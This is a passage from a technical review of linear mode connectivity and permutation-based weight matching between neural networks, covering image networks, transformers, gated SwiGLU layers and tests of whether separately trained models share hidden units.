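Entry $(i,j)$ of the score matrix is the similarity between the incoming weights of unit $i$ in A and unit $j$ in B, plus the similarity between their outgoing weights. No step can lower the total similarity, so the algorithm eventually stops, though possibly at an ordering that is only locally optimal. In a few tests with a shuffled copy of a network, it recovered the exact shuffle after three or four passes. The algorithm took 3 seconds for an MLP with three hidden layers and 33 seconds for ResNet50.

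One of their small examples shows why the outgoing weights matter. Two linear networks each compute approximately $f(x)=x$ and have two units in the first hidden layer, with incoming weights 1 and $1+\epsilon$ for a tiny $\epsilon$. In network A the output depends almost entirely on the first unit, and in B entirely on the second. Matching on incoming weights alone pairs first with first and second with second, and the averaged network outputs about $0.5x$. Matching on outgoing weights as well swaps B's units, and the averaged network then outputs about $x$.

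The third method adjusts the permutation by gradient descent to minimise the loss of the averaged network itself. A permutation cannot change gradually, so the method uses a straight-through estimator (STE): it keeps a set of freely adjustable weights, rounds them to the nearest permuted version of B to compute the loss, and applies the gradient to the unrounded weights. This method found the lowest barriers but required far more computation.

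### Results on image networks

| Networks | Data | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, three hidden layers of 512 units | MNIST | no barrier |
| VGG-16 and ResNet20, standard width | CIFAR-10 | a barrier remains |
| ResNet20, 32 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | no barrier |
| ResNet50, standard width | ImageNet | barrier 67% lower than without matching |

The wide ResNet20 pair was the first demonstration of a barrier-free line between independently trained ResNets. Ainsworth and colleagues also reported failures with narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG on MNIST, and MNIST networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate. They also failed with ConvNeXt, an image network whose design allows few units to be swapped.

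Earlier work had already merged networks by matching units. Singh and Jaggi (2020) used optimal transport, which divides a unit's weight among several partners, as soft matching does. Their method, OT-Fusion, goes through the layers once from input to output. In Ainsworth and colleagues' comparison, its weight-based version gave a merged VGG11 with 85.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 86.57% for weight matching. With ResNet50 on ImageNet the gap was enormous, 1.38% against 51.01%. Most of it seems to come from the number of passes, since weight matching limited to a single pass reached only about 7%. (These figures come from the developers of the competing method.)

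A merged network can have a lower loss than the networks it was made from without being more accurate. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks, the test loss fell by 43%, but the accuracy was 98.31%, slightly below the 98.54% to 98.71% of the originals. The merged network made more mistakes but was less overconfident about them. The accuracy barrier is therefore worth reporting alongside the loss barrier.

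*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that existing evidence showed only that some permutation connects any two networks. The stronger claim is that each network has a single ordering of its hidden units that connects it to all the others at once. For three networks, the paper found that barriers fall as width increases, which it presents as the first evidence that the stronger claim may hold under some conditions. However, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu (2025) found that the barrier after permutation showed double descent in two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate a fixed teacher network, so over some range of widths, wider networks had higher barriers.

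### Variance collapse

Averaging has a side effect even when the pairing is good. Suppose that a unit's input to its nonlinearity (its preactivation) is $a$ in one network and $b$ in the other, that both have variance 1, and that their correlation is $r$. In the first layer, averaging the weights averages the preactivations exactly, and

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{a+b}2\right)=\frac{1+1+2r}4=\frac{1+r}2 .$$

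The variance is unchanged when $r=1$, but when $r=0.3$ it falls to 0.65 and the standard deviation falls to 0.81. If every layer shrank its signal by the same factor, the standard deviation after ten layers would be about 0.12, and the later layers would receive far weaker inputs than any in training. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) named this effect variance collapse in *REPAIR*.

Averaging should harm a bilinear layer more, because it weakens both branches. If the two branches are independent with mean zero, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with its counterpart in the other network, averaging leaves each branch with 0.65 of its original variance and their product with $0.65^2\approx0.42$.

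REPAIR corrects the collapse by rescaling the merged network's preactivations so that each unit varies about as much as it did in the original networks. For $r=0.3$ that means multiplying by $1/\sqrt{0.65}\approx1.24$. It needs some data to measure the variances, but no retraining. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) say it lowers barriers further than alignment alone. In networks with batch normalisation, which divides each unit's signal by a stored standard deviation, recomputing the stored values on the merged network has much the same effect. Ainsworth and colleagues adopted this step for ImageNet at the suggestion of REPAIR's developers. All the methods in their ResNet50 comparison used recomputed values, but this was not enough by itself, as plain averaging still did slightly worse than OT-Fusion's 1.38%.

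Rescaling restores the size of a signal but not its content. The correlation between the merged preactivation and either original is

$$\mathrm{corr}\!\left(\frac{a+b}2,\ a\right)=\sqrt{\frac{1+r}2},$$

which is 0.81 for $r=0.3$ and still 0.71 for two unrelated units. No multiplication can change these values. A merged unit can therefore resemble both of its parents fairly well even if the parents barely resemble each other, and a corrected network might work with pairs that few people would call matched.

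### What the permutations align

*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) found that weight matching hardly changes the distance between the two networks, which counts against the obvious explanation that it succeeds by bringing them close together. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation. It assumes that the two weight vectors were equally long and perpendicular before matching. If matching then reduces the distance between them by a fraction $q$, their cosine becomes $1-(1-q)^2$.

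| Network | Data | Barrier at the midpoint | Reduction in distance | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 6.6% | 0.13 |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.167 | 7.0% | 0.13 |
| MLP | Fashion-MNIST | −0.183 | 17.9% | 0.33 |
| MLP | MNIST | −0.033 | 20.3% | 0.36 |

Networks made of near copies would have a cosine close to 1. The matched networks are too far apart for a local approximation of the loss to apply. A second-order Taylor expansion predicts barriers of about 3.0 for VGG11 and 7.5 for ResNet20, many times the measured ones. Matched units with low cosines could still behave alike, however, if their weights agree in the part that acts on the inputs they receive and differ everywhere else.

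To explain the low barriers, Ito and colleagues split each weight matrix into singular directions, $W=\sum_i s_i\,u_iv_i^\top$. Each term reads the input along $v_i$ and writes along $u_i$ with strength $s_i$. Permuting units changes the directions but not the singular values $s_i$. This costs little, because the singular values of hidden layers were almost identical across ten independently trained networks. For one layer, the inner product that weight matching maximises becomes

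$$\sum_{i,j}s_i^A s_j^B\,\big(u_i^A\cdot\Pi u_j^B\big)\big(v_i^A\cdot\Pi' v_j^B\big),$$

where $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$ reorder the layer's outputs and inputs. Two directions of strength 10 count a hundred times as much as two of strength 1, so the best permutation mainly aligns the strongest directions. Ito and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks and found that activation matching works on the same principle. The strong directions largely determine a layer's output, so aligning them is enough to preserve the function even though most of the weights still disagree.

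A singular direction usually involves many units, and aligning a few such directions is much easier than matching every unit. If the leading directions of two networks were unrelated lists of 512 random numbers from a normal distribution, sorting both lists in increasing order would give them a correlation above 0.99. A permutation can thus align one direction almost perfectly even if no unit has a counterpart in the other network. Aligning more directions is harder because the same permutation has to suit them all. A permutation that aligns the leading directions is therefore better evidence that the networks' subspaces agree than that their individual units do.

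Ito and colleagues found that the STE's permutations lower the barrier between two networks without aligning the singular directions. These permutations did worse than weight matching at connecting three or more networks. Presumably the STE finds permutations that make one particular average work, whether or not they match corresponding units.

### Very wide networks connect without alignment

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that sufficiently wide networks could be averaged without alignment. The table gives the accuracy lost at the midpoint, in percentage points, for MLPs and VGG-11 at 16 times the standard width and ResNet-20 at 32 times.

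| Network | Data | No permutation | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MLP | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Matching made the averaged network worse in three of the four cases, although results varied a lot between merges. Randomly shuffling one network's units before averaging did little harm, so the networks' connection cannot have depended on units that happened to share an index.

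Ito and colleagues explain the result in terms of two conditions. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two networks' activations in some layer, and suppose that the merged network's activation there is proportional to $a+b$. The averaged weights of the next layer then give a preactivation proportional to

$$(W^A+W^B)(a+b)=W^Aa+W^Bb+W^Ab+W^Ba .$$

The first condition is that the cross terms $W^Ab$ and $W^Ba$ are close to zero, so each network's weights produce almost no output from the other network's activations. The second is that ReLU is nearly additive, so applying it to the sum $W^Aa+W^Bb$ gives almost the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. If both conditions hold and biases have no effect, the next layer's activation is again proportional to the sum of the two original activations. By induction, the merged network's output in layer $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$ times the sum of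 the original outputs. The merged network therefore ranks the classes in the same order as an ensemble that runs both networks and averages their outputs.

The shrinking factor is a severe form of variance collapse, but it does not change which class the network predicts. In a three-layer network, if the correct one of two classes leads by 8 logits in both originals, it leads by $(8+8)/2^3=2$ in the merged network, and its probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.88. Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied the outputs by a constant, fitted on a fifth of the test set, before computing the loss. The loss barrier approached zero only with this calibration.

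The conditions hold because most units are almost inactive in wide networks trained with strong weight decay. Suppose each network has 200 active units in random positions. In a layer of 512 units, about 78 positions would be active in both networks, but in a layer of 8,192, only about 5 would be. Averaging the wider layers therefore combines most active units with almost inactive ones, so the merged layer contains both networks side by side. Ito and colleagues found that this kind of overlap fell as width increased. When they reduced the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers appeared in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and both conditions failed.

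Weight decay may also explain why Entezari and colleagues saw no benefit from widening VGG and ResNet, since they trained without it and at smaller widths. The finding is harder to compare with Git Re-Basin's best result, which used a ResNet20 of the same relative width but a weight decay of 0.0005. Both width and the permutation could have contributed to that result. All these experiments used small image datasets, so it is unknown whether a language model of ordinary width comes near this regime.

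### Inferring matched units from a low barrier

The argument that a low barrier reflects agreement between individual units starts from networks of moderate width. Averaging their weights fails with the units in their original order but works with them in a particular other order, so that order must contain information about how the two networks correspond. The order is not just an accident of the final weights, since *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* found that one permutation can align two networks at each step of their training. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, Benzing and colleagues even connected networks at initialisation with a permutation found at the end of training.

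Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, consider networks whose architecture deliberately breaks the permutation symmetry. They argue that if two such networks connect without alignment, the same features must have settled in the same units. This argument does not generalise to very wide networks, which also connect without alignment but stay connected when their units are randomly shuffled, so their features cannot need fixed positions. Shuffling is therefore a good control for any claim of this sort, because a barrier that stays low under random permutations does not show which units correspond.

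Passing that control still doesn't establish that individual units match. The permutation may have aligned a few strong directions that are each spread over many units. The correlation within pairs may be as low as 0.3, with rescaling restoring the variance lost in averaging. Units with little effect on the output can be paired with any other unit with little change in the loss. The barrier is a single number for thousands of pairs, so it cannot show how many of them are well matched.

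Permutations can help even in linear networks, whose hidden units have no fixed identity. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues consider deep linear networks with invertible square weight matrices. With one hidden layer, the perfect solutions form two separate regions, distinguished by the sign of a determinant. Swapping two hidden units flips that sign and moves a solution to the other region, so a permutation can always put two solutions in the same region. A permutation can therefore improve connectivity without matching units, although this is not linear mode connectivity, because the paths within a region are generally curved.

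A better test is to compare matches across three networks. If units have real counterparts, matching A to B and then B to C should give the same partners as matching A to C directly. In a layer of 4,096 units, unrelated permutations would agree on about one unit. The share of units that pass estimates unit-level agreement, which the loss barrier does not measure, although duplicate units would lower this share. Another check is to measure the correlations within matched pairs on fresh data and compare them with the rotation baseline.

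### Why matching units can still have a high barrier

A high barrier does not prove that two networks disagree, because the search may have missed a good permutation. Simulated annealing failed on deep networks for which weight matching later succeeded at greater width, and Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network.

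Some networks share units, yet no permutation can connect them. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two tiny networks, each with two hidden layers of two units, that classify points in a square by whether $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$. One network tests $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, and the other does the reverse. None of the four possible permutations connects them. Working through their weights shows that, in both networks, one unit in the second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and the other computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. The barrier arises because the networks compute these values from different first-layer units. With the units in their original order, the first-layer weights cancel at the midpoint, so the averaged network's output doesn't depend on its input.

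Differences of scale can also create a barrier between identical units. If a ReLU unit has weights $(w,p)$ in one network and $(cw,\,p/c)$ in the other, the averaged unit is too strong by a factor of

$$\frac{1+c}2\cdot\frac{1+1/c}2=\frac{2+c+1/c}4 ,$$

which is about 3 for $c=10$ and grows without limit. Entezari and colleagues set this symmetry aside because SGD tends to balance the sizes of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

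Balancing does not fix sign differences, which matter for gated layers. Two matching SwiGLU units can have opposite value and output vectors. Averaging them sets both vectors to zero, which removes the unit from the merged network. If the signs are random, this would happen to half of all perfectly matched units. Transformers also need their residual streams rotated into alignment, as Li and Shen do before merging, so a high barrier after permutation alone could simply mean that the alignment was incomplete.

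## Aligning transformers, with and without gated layers

Reordering MLP units is not enough to align two independently trained transformers, because their residual streams also differ by a rotation and each attention head has its own internal coordinates. Before averaging the weights, Theus and colleagues solve for the rotation and the order of the heads and MLP units, and Li and Shen also solve for the coordinates inside each head. The loss barriers between the aligned models are far lower than those between unaligned ones, but it is hard to tell how much of the reduction comes from pairing the right MLP units.

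### The order of work

The alignment starts with the residual stream, which the whole model shares, and ends with single units, because the weights of two units can't be compared until both models' streams have the same axes.

The first step moves the normalisation gains into the neighbouring weights and, as described earlier, turns any LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

The second step finds the rotation $R$ between the streams. Let the rows of $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the vectors with which each model reads from and writes to its stream, including the token embeddings. The best rotation solves

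$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\ \|M_A-M_BR^\top\|_F ,$$

and it comes from the same singular value decomposition as the Procrustes alignment of activations described earlier. For example, if one token has the embedding $(1,0)$ in A and $(0,1)$ in B, and another has $(0,1)$ in A and $(-1,0)$ in B, turning B's stream clockwise by 90 degrees makes both agree. Li and Shen also fit a single scale factor for the whole stream.

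This only works if the rows of the two tables correspond. The embedding rows correspond from the start because both models use the same vocabulary. The rows for attention heads and MLP units correspond only after those heads and units have been matched, so the investigator repeats the steps several times. In small vision transformers, Theus and colleagues found that the barrier fell with each round and levelled off after five. When they allowed the stream's axes to be reordered but not rotated, repeating the steps brought no significant improvement.

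The third step pairs attention heads. A head uses query and key matrices to decide how much each token draws on every other token, and value and output matrices to decide what it copies. Only two products matter for its function, $F=W_Q^\top W_K$ and $G=W_OW_V$, because any invertible map inserted between the two factors of a product cancels against its inverse. (Rotary position encodings, which turn queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, restrict this freedom for $F$.) The cost of pairing head $i$ in A with head $j$ in B is therefore

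$$\|F_i^A-RF_j^BR^\top\|_F^2+\|G_i^A-RG_j^BR^\top\|_F^2 ,$$

and the linear assignment problem gives the cheapest pairing. Li and Shen then solve for the maps inside each head separately, a step that Theus and colleagues omit.

The MLP units come last. In an ordinary MLP, the score of a pair is the inner product of their input vectors plus that of their output vectors, after rotation. A gated layer adds a third term, and one permutation $\Pi$ has to serve all three matrices:

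$$\max_{\Pi}\ \langle W_A,\ \Pi W_BR^\top\rangle+\langle V_A,\ \Pi V_BR^\top\rangle+\langle P_A,\ RP_B\Pi^\top\rangle .$$

Unit $i$ in A and unit $j$ in B then have the score

$$s_{ij}=w_i^A\cdot Rw_j^B+v_i^A\cdot Rv_j^B+p_i^A\cdot Rp_j^B .$$

Once $R$ is fixed, reordering the units of one MLP layer affects no other layer's weights, so each layer is a separate assignment problem. This is simpler than in the networks of Git Re-Basin, where the best order for a layer's units depended on the order of the units in neighbouring layers.

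The gated score can penalize a correct match, and the published objectives do not fix this. A SwiGLU unit's exact counterpart may have the signs of both its value and output vectors flipped. If all the vectors have length one, such a counterpart scores $1-1-1=-1$, while an unrelated unit scores about 0, so the search would favor the wrong unit. Replacing the last two terms with $|v_i^A\cdot Rv_j^B+p_i^A\cdot Rp_j^B|$ would fix this, provided the lengths of $v$ and $p$ have already been balanced.

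### Four classes of symmetry and learned matching

Theus and colleagues sort the symmetries of a transformer into four classes, from the most restrictive to the most permissive.

| Class | Permitted change | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reordering | GELU units |
| Semi-permutation | reordering, and splitting one unit among several | ReLU units, attention heads |
| Orthogonal | rotation and reflection | the residual stream under RMSNorm |
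| Invertible | any reversible linear map | inside an attention head |

Their table of classes does not mention gated layers. By their reasoning, a SwiGLU unit belongs with the ReLU units, because it can be split into two units that keep its gate vector and divide its value vector in any proportion. But splitting a unit takes up extra places in the layer. If two layers have the same width, a semi-permutation has to give each unit exactly one place, so it is just an ordinary permutation and adds nothing when matching two runs of the same architecture.

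The paper's main method, learned matching, starts from the weight-matching solution and adjusts it by gradient descent. At each step it averages the two models with a random weight between 0.4 and 0.6, computes the training loss of the averaged model, and changes the transformations to reduce that loss. The original weights of the two models never change. The method learns the permutations using the straight-through estimator from Git Re-Basin, which here rounds a freely adjustable matrix to the nearest permutation.

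The vision transformers (ViTs) in the experiments had six layers with 512 hidden units each and were trained from four random seeds. The language models were two small versions of GPT-2, also with six layers. All of the models had ordinary MLPs. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Method | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
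| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream axes only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Weight matching removes most of the barrier without data, and learning removes the rest in the ViTs. The fourth row shows that this requires rotating the stream. Theus and colleagues also connected ViTs of widths 256 and 512, although the loss rose near the smaller model.

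Theus and colleagues then compared the transformations before and after learning. The permutations of heads and MLP units were essentially unchanged, and nearly all of the difference was in the rotation. Weight matching had rotated the residual stream by angles spread almost evenly around the circle, as expected if the two runs' axes are unrelated. Most of the angles that learning added were below 45 degrees. They call these adjustments minor, which understates them, since a direction turned by 45 degrees has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its original direction.

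Soft permutations blend several units of one model into each position. Using them improved the averaged model near the midpoint, but the transformed model no longer computed exactly the same function as the original. The improvement might mean that some units correspond only as groups, or it could come from the extra freedom to fit the loss.

### Billion-parameter models

Li and Shen applied the same steps to much larger public checkpoints, with two main changes to learned matching. They also learned the invertible maps inside the attention heads, and they transformed both models instead of only one, which they call dual learned matching. The "enhanced" version in the table has only the first change.

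| Method | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 6.57 | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.50 | 6.48 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 2.00 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Enhanced learned matching | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Transforming both models gives no additional freedom. Rotating A by one matrix and B by another is the same as rotating B relative to A and then rotating the whole averaged model, which does not change its output. Li and Shen prove this for all their transformations, so the improvement from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia-160M must come from an easier optimisation problem. Each barrier in the table is therefore only an upper limit, which a better search might lower.

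A low barrier in this experiment is also less impressive than it sounds, because the learning step used text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the barriers were measured on that collection's test set. The transformations can't change either original model, but they can adapt the models on the line between them to this kind of text, and they seem to have done so. For Pythia-6.9B, the two originals have perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0, while the model one tenth of the way along the line has 9.7. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) The midpoint has a perplexity of 15.7. Its loss is 0.18 higher than the originals', which is the reported barrier, but 0.48 higher than the loss at the best point on the line.

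The alignment has many free parameters available for such adaptation. A rotation of Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional residual stream has about 295,000, and the maps inside its 144 attention heads have up to 1.2 million more. Li and Shen trained these parameters on about 400 million tokens.

The averaged models lose accuracy on other tasks. At 410 million parameters, accuracy on SciQ, a set of school science questions, was 81.5% for the original model, 31.5% after plain averaging and 60.0% after dual learned matching. On ARC-Easy, the three figures were 51.9%, 29.7% and 35.7%. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText does not yet imply that the averaged model keeps its other abilities.

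### Evidence about single units

In the large models, pairing MLP units seems to contribute almost nothing. Weight matching includes the MLP permutation, yet it lowered Pythia-160M's barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04, and it raised the barriers for the 410M and 1B models. Nearly all of the reduction came from learning the continuous transformations. When Li and Shen also learned the permutations, no assignment changed and the barrier stayed the same.

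But the unaligned models average so badly that partial progress in weight matching barely changes the barrier. The plain average of the two ViT-Base models labels 0.1% of images correctly, which is chance for 1,000 classes. The plain average of the two Pythia-160M models has a perplexity of about 36,000, not far from the roughly 50,000 expected from guessing evenly over the vocabulary. Weight matching brought the worst perplexity down to roughly 28,000. A 12-layer network could have many correctly paired units and still fail this badly if the rotation were slightly off in every layer. This would also explain why weight matching did so much better in the six-layer models of Theus and colleagues, although the models in each of their pairs also had the same training data.

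The lack of flips is also ambiguous. Weight matching may have already found the best partners, or the optimiser may have been unable to move away from its starting point. A permutation changes only in jumps, and two units swap only if the underlying numbers move far enough to change the rounding. Li and Shen describe permutations as hard to optimise in their setting, so the second explanation is plausible.

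A control experiment could distinguish these possibilities by replacing the MLP permutations with random ones and keeping everything else the same, including how the rotation and attention maps are learned. If Pythia-160M's barrier stayed near 0.18, pairing the right units would be irrelevant to the result. If the barrier rose sharply, the original permutations must contain information about how the layers correspond, though possibly only about their strongest directions.

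Neither paper reports this control. Li and Shen removed other components one at a time. Without the learned maps between value and output matrices, the barrier for Pythia-160M doubled to 0.37, and without those between queries and keys it stayed at 0.18. Theus and colleagues came closer when they started learned matching with no prior alignment. A barrier remained after 15 passes through the data, whereas starting from weight matching removed it within one or two. However, the unaligned start also discarded the rotation, so we can't tell which of the two omissions left the barrier in place.

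In the most similar published test, Ito and colleagues shuffled the units of image networks that were many times wider than usual and found that the averaged networks still worked. Those networks had no attention layers and no learned rotation.

A follow-up gives a stronger reason for caution at ordinary widths. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, choose permutations that keep two networks from interfering with each other, without looking for similar units. If $a$ and $b$ are the networks' activations in a layer and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the weights that read them in the next layer, they minimise the average over inputs of

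$$\|W_A\Pi b\|^2+\|W_B\Pi^\top a\|^2 .$$

This tends to put B's active units in positions that A's next layer doesn't use, and vice versa. The table shows the accuracy of the averaged networks.

| Network | Originals | Plain average | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| VGG-11, standard width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
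| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |

In the two convolutional networks, avoiding interference worked better than pairing similar units. It even worked when one network was trained on handwritten digits and the other on pictures of clothing. Adding their weights produced a merged network whose outputs had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the averaged outputs of the originals. So a permutation can make two networks compatible by pairing active units with inactive ones, which is nearly the opposite of pairing similar units.

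That is probably not what happened in the transformers. Their MLP permutations came from weight matching, which is designed to pair similar units, and in the small ViTs the learned rotation stayed fairly close to the one that made the weights most alike. This is evidence about how the method chose the pairs, but it doesn't measure how good they are. Ito and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

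### The gated models

Pythia's MLPs have no gates, so none of the language-model results so far concern gated layers. Li and Shen also tested two gated pairs, one of 1.8-billion-parameter models from Hugging Face with the Llama architecture, and the other of OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and its "Twin". A gated layer has three weight matrices where an ordinary MLP has two, so designers often reduce the hidden width from 4 times that of the stream to about 8/3. OLMo-7B uses SwiGLU and has a stream width of 4,096, so applying this ratio and rounding up to a multiple of 128 gives its 11,008 hidden units.

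| Pair | MLP | Barrier, plain averaging | Barrier, dual learned matching | Perplexity of the originals | Worst perplexity on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | ordinary | 5.91 | 0.19 | 15.9 and 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | gated | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | ordinary | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| OLMo-7B | gated | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

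Both gated pairs have higher barriers than the Pythia pairs closest to them in size, and OLMo's is more than eight times that of Pythia-6.9B. It would be a mistake to put this down to the gates, because the pairs differ in many other ways:

- The two Pythia models in each pair learned from nearly the same text, the Pile with and without duplicates. One Hugging Face model learned from the Pile and the other from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages.
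- Pythia's training covered about 300 billion tokens. The "2T" in the name of OLMo's twin stands for two trillion, which leaves far more time for two runs to drift apart.
- Li and Shen describe all the checkpoints as independently trained but do not say whether the two models in a pair began from separate random weights. If the Pythia pairs shared theirs, they would not be independent runs in the sense used here, and their low barriers would be less surprising.
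- The learning rate for OLMo's transformations was lower than for Pythia-6.9B's, over the same 20,000 steps, so the search may have stopped further from its best result.
- Reversed signs may remain in the gated layers. Li and Shen list the rescaling of the value branch among the symmetries, but their algorithm does not learn it. Gradient descent would struggle to reverse a sign anyway, since the factor would have to pass through zero on the way from 1 to −1.

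Only the last problem in the list is specific to gated layers, and it could raise the barrier even if every unit had a perfect counterpart. But gating can't be the whole explanation, given the gap between the two gated pairs. The smallest Pythia pair, with 14 million parameters and no gates, also has a higher barrier (0.86) than the Hugging Face pair.

### Transferring reasoning skill between SwiGLU models

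*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* uses the gated objective to help transfer reasoning skill from one model to another. Nemotron-Nano is a reasoning model that NVIDIA built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Subtracting the Llama model's weights from Nemotron-Nano's gives a vector that represents the added skill, and adding this vector to a different model, Tulu3-8B, transfers some of it. Because the vector is added weight by weight, the transfer should work better if Tulu3's units and attention heads line up with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the paper aligns them first.

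Tulu3's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks was 29.3%. It rose to 63.3% with the skill vector alone, to 63.8% after alignment by activations and to 64.4% after alignment by weights. Nemotron-Nano scored 69.7%. Most of the gain from alignment by weights came from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems.

None of that gain came from reordering SwiGLU units, because weight matching always returned the identity permutation. This is expected, since all three models descend from Llama-3.1-Base and were not trained independently. In the paper's breakdown, the largest improvement came from rotations inside the attention layers.

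The identity result is still a useful check on the gated objective because it shows that the search finds the right partners in real SwiGLU layers when those partners are known in advance. But the test was easy, because fine-tuning usually leaves a unit's three vectors close to where they started, with the same signs and in the same stream coordinates. The true counterpart should therefore outscore the layer's other 14,335 units by a wide margin.

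## Testing whether gated layers share units across runs

The percentages for GPT-2 and Pythia come from ungated layers, and the merging experiments on gated models did not test the pairing of MLP units separately. More direct evidence on SwiGLU units comes from Zhu and colleagues, who wanted to find out whether one published language model descends from another, for example by fine-tuning or pruning.

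The test checks whether two models are related by looking for hidden units they have in common. If separate runs converged on the same units, the test would wrongly classify independent models as related. The rate of this error is therefore evidence about how much separate runs share units.

### Matching the same units twice

The test runs both models on the same text and records each unit's gate signal, before SiLU, and its value signal. It then computes the cosines between all pairs of gate signals across the two models and uses them to find the best one-to-one matching, a permutation $\pi_g$. Repeating this with the value signals alone gives a second permutation, $\pi_v$.

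If unit 17 in one model has a true counterpart, unit 302 in the other, both matchings should pair 17 with 302. If unit 17 has no counterpart, there is little reason for the two matchings to choose the same partner. The Spearman correlation measures how well they agree over a layer of $N$ units:

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i}\big(\pi_g(i)-\pi_v(i)\big)^2}{N(N^2-1)} .$$

The correlation $r$ between two permutations is 1 if they are identical and averages zero if they are unrelated. A standard formula converts $r$ into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the permutations were unrelated. Fisher's method then sums the logarithms of the layers' p-values to give one value for the pair of models.

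A weakness of this correlation is that it depends on how the units are numbered, although the numbering is meaningless. Suppose that in a layer of five units, the gate matching gives the partners (3, 1, 5, 2, 4). If the value matching gives (3, 1, 4, 2, 5), the two matchings agree on three units and $r=0.9$. If the value matching gives (3, 5, 1, 2, 4) instead, they still agree on three units, but $r=-0.6$, because the formula gives partial credit for partners with nearby numbers. In a layer of thousands of units, these effects mostly average out, but they make the test less sensitive.

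### Tests that depend on the numbering

Zhu and colleagues also used simpler tests that rely on how the units are numbered. One matches the rows of the two models' value matrices and correlates the resulting permutation with the original order. Another does the same with activations. A third compares the distance between the two models' weights with the distances after 99 random reorderings of one model's units. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's numbering, so all three tests detect the relationship easily.

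For independent runs, these tests must return p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the runs have learned. Every unit's initial weights come from the same distribution, and SGD and Adam treat all units alike, so a run is equally likely to end with its units in any order. Even if two runs learned exactly the same 11,008 units, the permutation matching them would be random, and its correlation with the original order would be no higher than chance. For the first and second generations of Llama, the tests based on value weights and on activations gave p-values of 0.60 and 0.25, which are no evidence that the two models have different units.

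This argument does not apply to the two-branch test, because renumbering a model's units changes both matchings together, so shared units would still make them agree. No theorem guarantees evenly spread values for this test, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, so the values it returns for independent models are informative.

### Results for Llama and OLMo

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which has 32 gated layers. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related and 141 were independent. Every related pair had a p-value of at most $2.2\times10^{-308}$, the limit of the computer's number format. The p-values for the independent pairs were close to evenly spread between 0 and 1, both for single layers and after pooling across layers. For instance, Llama 2 had p-values of 0.049 with the original Llama, 0.286 with OpenLLaMA and 0.941 with AmberChat.

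The 141 pairs are not independent, because the 21 models derive from six base models, and two fine-tuned versions of the same base model will give similar results when compared with a third model. The six base models form only 15 pairs, and among 15 evenly spread values, one below 0.05 would not be surprising.

The models in these pairs also differ in more than their starting weights. For a closer comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo-7B architecture on the same dataset, using different initial weights and data orders.

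| Training tokens | Two-branch test | Value weights against numbering | Activations against numbering | Weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.809 | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.443 | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.06 |
| 10 billion | 0.343 | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.93 |
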